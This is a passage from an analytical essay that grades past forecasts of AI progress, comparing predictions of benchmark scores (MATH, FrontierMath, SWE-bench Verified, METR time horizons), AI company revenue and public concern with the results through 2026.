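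Generalists may also be less reliable over long periods. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. That might help explain the Olympiad forecasts, but it is a weaker explanation for Hypermind's forecast, which Minerva beat within a year.

Forecasters had very little data for MATH. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, recalled that the only results in mid-2021 were for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He argued that with so few results, forecasters should have given a wider range, with more than a 5% chance of a score as high as 80%. He also suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. For example, scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, an increase of 2.50 in log-odds, almost the same as the 2.61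 on MATH.

Evans admitted that his argument relied on hindsight, and one example chosen after the result isn't a base rate. Still, anyone could have collected such examples in 2021. Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* lists paying too little attention to fast progress on new language benchmarks among his mistakes. Scarce data on MATH is therefore a better excuse for a low median than for a narrow range.

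Forecasters gave intervals that were too narrow even when no interface forced them to. Lifland had one of the best records on Metaculus, and he was almost always right when he gave yes-or-no events very high or low probabilities. But his distributions for numerical questions put too little probability on extreme results. Steinhardt thought practice in calibration was the main reason his 95th percentile for MATH in 2024, 97.5%, held up better than the experts' 95%. Narrow intervals make any error more serious, but they can't explain why the errors on language benchmarks were in the same direction.

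Anchoring on current scores could explain why the forecasts were too low. One participant recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record beside the question and guessed that this lowered uninformed forecasters' estimates. The July median forecast for MMLU, 72.5%, was only 5 points above the record at the time. In the persuasion tournament, the superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, because they had failed to predict Minerva, but they later raised their forecasts. One tournament forecast cited the Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress.

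This evidence is only suggestive, because some superforecasters may not have had time to take Minerva into account. A proper test would hide the current score from half the forecasters.

The main reason the MATH forecasts were too low seems to be that forecasters didn't foresee how much developers would improve their methods. Without voting among many solutions, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still more than twice the forecast. To predict 50%, someone would have had to expect voting, better step-by-step reasoning and training on mathematical text, none of which was exotic. Lifland thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models.

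Some of the surprise also came from results that labs hadn't yet published. One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasters outside the labs can allow for the chance that a lab already has a better model than the published ones.

After the first year, one reader asked whether to bet on faster progress than the crowd expected. The second year's results show that doing this mechanically can make a forecast worse. Hypermind's forecast for MATH in 2022 was too low by 1.94 in log-odds. If Steinhardt had added that amount to his 73% median for 2023, he would have predicted 95% and missed by 25 points instead of 3. On MMLU, adding the previous year's miss of 0.45 would have raised Hypermind's forecast from 72.5% to 80%, closer to the actual 86.4%. An upward correction is useful for forecasters who still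 use the method that produced the error, but Steinhardt had already changed his.

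## Checking the record: forecasts made since late 2024

Most people who forecast benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022 underestimated them. The AI Digest survey for 2025, by contrast, mainly attracted people who already expected AI to improve quickly. Their median forecasts were good on most benchmarks, but they put AI companies' revenue at about half its actual level. Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2026 have mostly been too low again.

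### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 people, mostly through X and AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety but not among forecasters in general.

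OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so people who answered late had higher starting scores for some benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Starting score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
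| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts were almost exactly right. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high, the OSWorld forecast 13 points too low and the Cybench forecast 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close before it corrected the result upwards.

The OSWorld result also comes from a different test than the one people were forecasting. The maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. The RE-Bench result is Gemini 3 Pro's score, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better.

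People could also give 80% credible intervals, and between 127 and 149 did so for each benchmark. On average, 81% of the intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. They were much better calibrated than the narrow ranges in Carlini's quiz or the Hypermind contest. However, the people who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest. Everyone who answered a question was also scored against the same result, so this is a test on five outcomes rather than several hundred.

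People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters wrote and found two likely reasons for the low forecasts. Some forecasters pointed to the difficulty of the tasks but didn't extrapolate the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

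The starting score was also out of date. Binksmith and colleagues told people the record was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median forecast of 62% is 1.11 higher in log-odds than 35%. The same rise from 45% would have given 71%, so the old figure could account for about 9 of the 20 points.

People argued that SWE-bench Verified's coding tasks suited reasoning models, that companies were training hard for the benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 81%. Faulty problems probably don't explain it, since other analyses estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty.

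All the models that Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have together solved 87% of the problems. The forecast of 88% therefore required one system to solve more than all of them combined, which was a warning sign, at least in hindsight.

The starting score may explain much of the rest. The organisers had rejected o3's 71.7%, and the best score they accepted at the time was 62%. Going from 71.7% to 88% is a rise of 1.06 in log-odds, and the same rise from 62% gives 82.5%, less than 2 points above the result. This calculation is rough because some people started from 55%.

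### How o3 moved the forecasts

When the survey opened, the best FrontierMath score was 2%. Three weeks later, o3 raised the organisers' figure to 24%. Among people who answered before o3 was announced, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 10%, so the record passed it a year early. Among those who answered afterwards, the median was roughly 50%, about 10 points too high.

The overall median of 40% looks very accurate only because it combines these two groups. On the final leaderboard, 138 people had forecast before o3 and 275 after it. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been about as bad as the 2021 forecasts for MATH, and if it had opened the survey in January, the forecast would have been too high.

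A writer at Epoch AI thinks people, himself included, slightly overreacted to o3. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks those levels are a poor guide to which problems a model can solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

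"Overreacted" may be a little harsh on the people who answered after o3. They seem to have judged the coming year's progress about right but started from too high a score. Their starting score came from OpenAI's internal test, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower scores. o3's best score in Epoch AI's data is 18.7%. A rise from 24% to 50% is 1.15 in log-odds, and the same rise from 18.7% gives 42%.

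Forecasters can't foresee a result like o3's, but they can check how much one new result changes their forecast. The o3 result raised the median from 10% to 50% within weeks. Anyone who gave a 90% interval of 5 to 20% in early December had clearly not allowed for a new kind of model.

### Revenue and public concern

The same people also predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%. It rose to about 0.6%.

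The revenue question also had an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, still far too low, because revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted only about $17 billion. She first thought she had confused December's annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but then realised that this couldn't have made much difference because she had multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate.

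Benchmarks do seem to overstate real-world effects to some extent. RE-Bench, for example, is meant to measure AI research, but its tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike work on millions of lines of code. A model could beat the reference solutions and still be unable to run a research project. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Revenue is an exception, since it grew faster than even this optimistic group expected.

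The survey is better evidence that you can't predict AI's effects from benchmark scores alone. Respondents were about right on capabilities but wrong in opposite directions on revenue and public concern. A company's revenue also depends on its prices, its computing capacity and how quickly customers change their habits, and public concern depends on what else is in the news.

Revenue is hard to predict from capability, even with a formula linking the two. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Cotra forecast a 15-point rise for 2026. If the formula held for all three companies, their revenue would rise from about $30 billion to $305 billion, but Cotra predicted $110 billion. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the past relationship to last either, and its own median growth rates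 of five- to sevenfold a year would give roughly $150 billion to $210 billion. The same capability forecast is therefore compatible with revenue forecasts that differ almost threefold, so revenue data is a better starting point for predicting revenue.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a second survey, for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up research, and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January and covers developments up to the end of the year, so final results are not yet available. Cotra published her own forecasts the same month and graded them in August, which gives an early indication of how such predictions are doing.

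One forecast concerns METR's time horizon. METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time (the 50% horizon) or 80% of the time (the 80% horizon). In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of landing between 15 and roughly 40 hours. In her mid-year review, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that 24 hours already looked clearly too low by early March. METR had too few long tasks to measure a 24-hour horizon accurately, so the measure was reaching the limit of what it could measure accurately as the forecasts came due.

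She had also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. These were her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Area | Task given 80% | Verdict | Task given 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
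| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not yet, on track | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

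Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table alone supports this only weakly. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). About 60% of the period had passed by mid-August, so at a steady rate it would have completed three by then. It had completed three if the visual novel counts, which is on schedule, or four if the mathematics paper counts as well, which is a third faster.

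The criterion for the paper, for example, was ambiguous. AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures by then, but several people told Cotra that no system could explain its work well enough to write the paper unaided. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she considered the prediction beaten in spirit. She used two AI models to help with the grading, and they gave opposite answers on whether an AI had probably already organised a birthday party without anyone reporting it. She leaned towards no.

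Cotra didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as AI taking over nearly all AI research. One reason, which applies to benchmarks generally, was that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Her record fits this, since AI advanced much faster than she forecast in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, but remained far from managing the wedding task.

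### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a much broader panel of computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their errors.

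The panel has been too pessimistic about every benchmark it has forecast that has since moved much. The clearest account for FrontierMath is by Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI and careers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd says he joined in August 2025 and predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. The record reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, while he had expected 97% in 2030.

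The panel also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

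One reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best four earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. A system with a 14% chance on every problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and with many systems and several problem sets, one will eventually do that well by chance. But Todd gives a record of 53% by the end of 2025. If that refers to a set of the same size, it means eight problems out of 15. A system with a 14% chance on each would do that well less than once in 2,000 tries, so the panel's forecast was too low.

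Panelists disagreed widely about this benchmark. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The median doesn't show which panelists were closest to being right, and the institute hopes to identify them and see what else they believe.

The third measure is METR's 80% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May and started from a record of 1.5 hours.

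| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two forecasts with more than seven months to go. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track.

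The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach 8 hours around September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Some experts may have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that anyone would build enough long tasks to measure it. More likely, many extended the recent trend for the near date and relied on a general sense of AI's future for the distant one.

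The panel has slowly become somewhat more optimistic about AI's progress. Experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Electricity is an 8 on this scale and agriculture a 9.

Answers about such broad effects are harder to interpret than benchmark forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether slow, moderate or rapid progress would best match reality, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. These are different, because reality can be closer to "rapid progress" than to the other scenarios without closely resembling it. A reader objected to the reporting in a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute agreed to correct it.

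### *AI 2027*, graded three times

The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario by pace, with 100% meaning progress exactly as fast as predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. In July they revised this to about 75% as more data came in, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90%.

The rise comes partly from faster progress in 2026 and partly from the grading, since the August range leaves out the SWE-bench Verified prediction, which was far off.

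A drawing error in the graph of coding time horizons that the group published with the scenario also makes a large difference to the result. In February, the 80% horizon was moving at 0.66 times the pace predicted in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace that the group's model should have shown. A critic and a defender of the forecast could each quote one of these numbers in good faith.

Revenue again beat the forecast. OpenAI's annual rate reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Todd reports a much bigger gap for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as forecast. Like the survey, the scenario overestimated public concern about AI. It also had the Chinese government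 merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

*AI 2027* describes the course of events its writers considered most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that they overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. His date was later because he had added time for unknown mistakes in the model, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

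### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

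Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. He writes that it seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers, was a better guide to whether AI could find something new than he had expected.

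He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, these rises are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see almost no progress in the rise from 2% to 4%, and so will recognize the trend too late.

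Todd's ranking of the groups seems right for the period as a whole, but the panel's most recent survey doesn't fit it. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected an 8-hour horizon to arrive two years sooner than experts did. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses.

The verdict on company leaders' forecasts is the least certain, because they rarely give probabilities and people remember their boldest remarks. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked the claim seven months later and concluded that it was probably untrue even inside Anthropic.

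*2025 in AI predictions* collects many more such remarks. The entrepreneur Emad Mostaque said that by the next year AI would probably be better, faster and cheaper at any job done on a screen. His forecast was much too early, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 41% in November 2026. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, and he was close to right.

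Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He did not specify a success rate, so whether the prediction was early or late depends on which one is used. METR's 50% horizon had almost certainly reached eight hours by March, when Cotra already considered 24 hours too low for the year. The 80% horizon was only about three hours in May.

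### Why the verdicts differ

"About right", "too slow" and "too fast" can all be accurate descriptions of forecasts for a single benchmark. These are five forecasts for FrontierMath:

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, before o3 | December 2024 | about 10% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Survey, after o3 | December 2024 to January 2025 | about 50% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
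| Epoch AI's writer | May 2025 | above 50% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd | August 2025 or later | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Cotra | January 2026 | about 80% by end of 2026 | 94% by September |

The period a forecast covered matters most here. The record score rose by 0.78 in log-odds in the year from o3's 24% to the end of 2025, then by 3.13 in about nine months. Progress in 2026 was five times as fast, or four times as fast if the first period starts from Epoch AI's 18.7% for o3. If a group had expected the same steady, rapid progress in both years, its forecasts would have been slightly too high for 2025 and much too low for 2026.

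This also shows that a yes-or-no result is a poor measure of how well someone predicted the timing. Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No. Someone who bet on Yes lost despite being wrong by less than nine months, while someone who confidently expected 85% only in 2030 won despite being wrong by more than three years.

Half the people in the AI Digest survey expected human-level AI by 2030, while the panel's median expert expected a comparable milestone around 2050, assuming it comes this century. The survey's respondents chose to answer a questionnaire about rapid AI progress, so their good benchmark forecasts are weak evidence of how well AI professionals in general would forecast. The panel represents expert opinion better, although its forecasts of AI progress were less accurate in this period.

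The remaining differences come from what people were forecasting. SWE-bench Verified scores rose more slowly than both the survey and *AI 2027* predicted, although Cybench and FrontierMath scores beat expectations in one year or the other. Revenue beat nearly every forecast, including those of the survey and *AI 2027* and Cotra's for 2025. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out to be an exception. Public concern was lower than both the survey and *AI 2027* predicted. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

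A forecaster who concluded from the 2025 survey only that optimists had overestimated coding benchmark scores, and so lowered their forecasts, would have done badly in 2026. It is safer to correct a known cause of error, such as an outdated starting score or a step measured in percentage points, because that helps whether progress in the next year is fast or slow.
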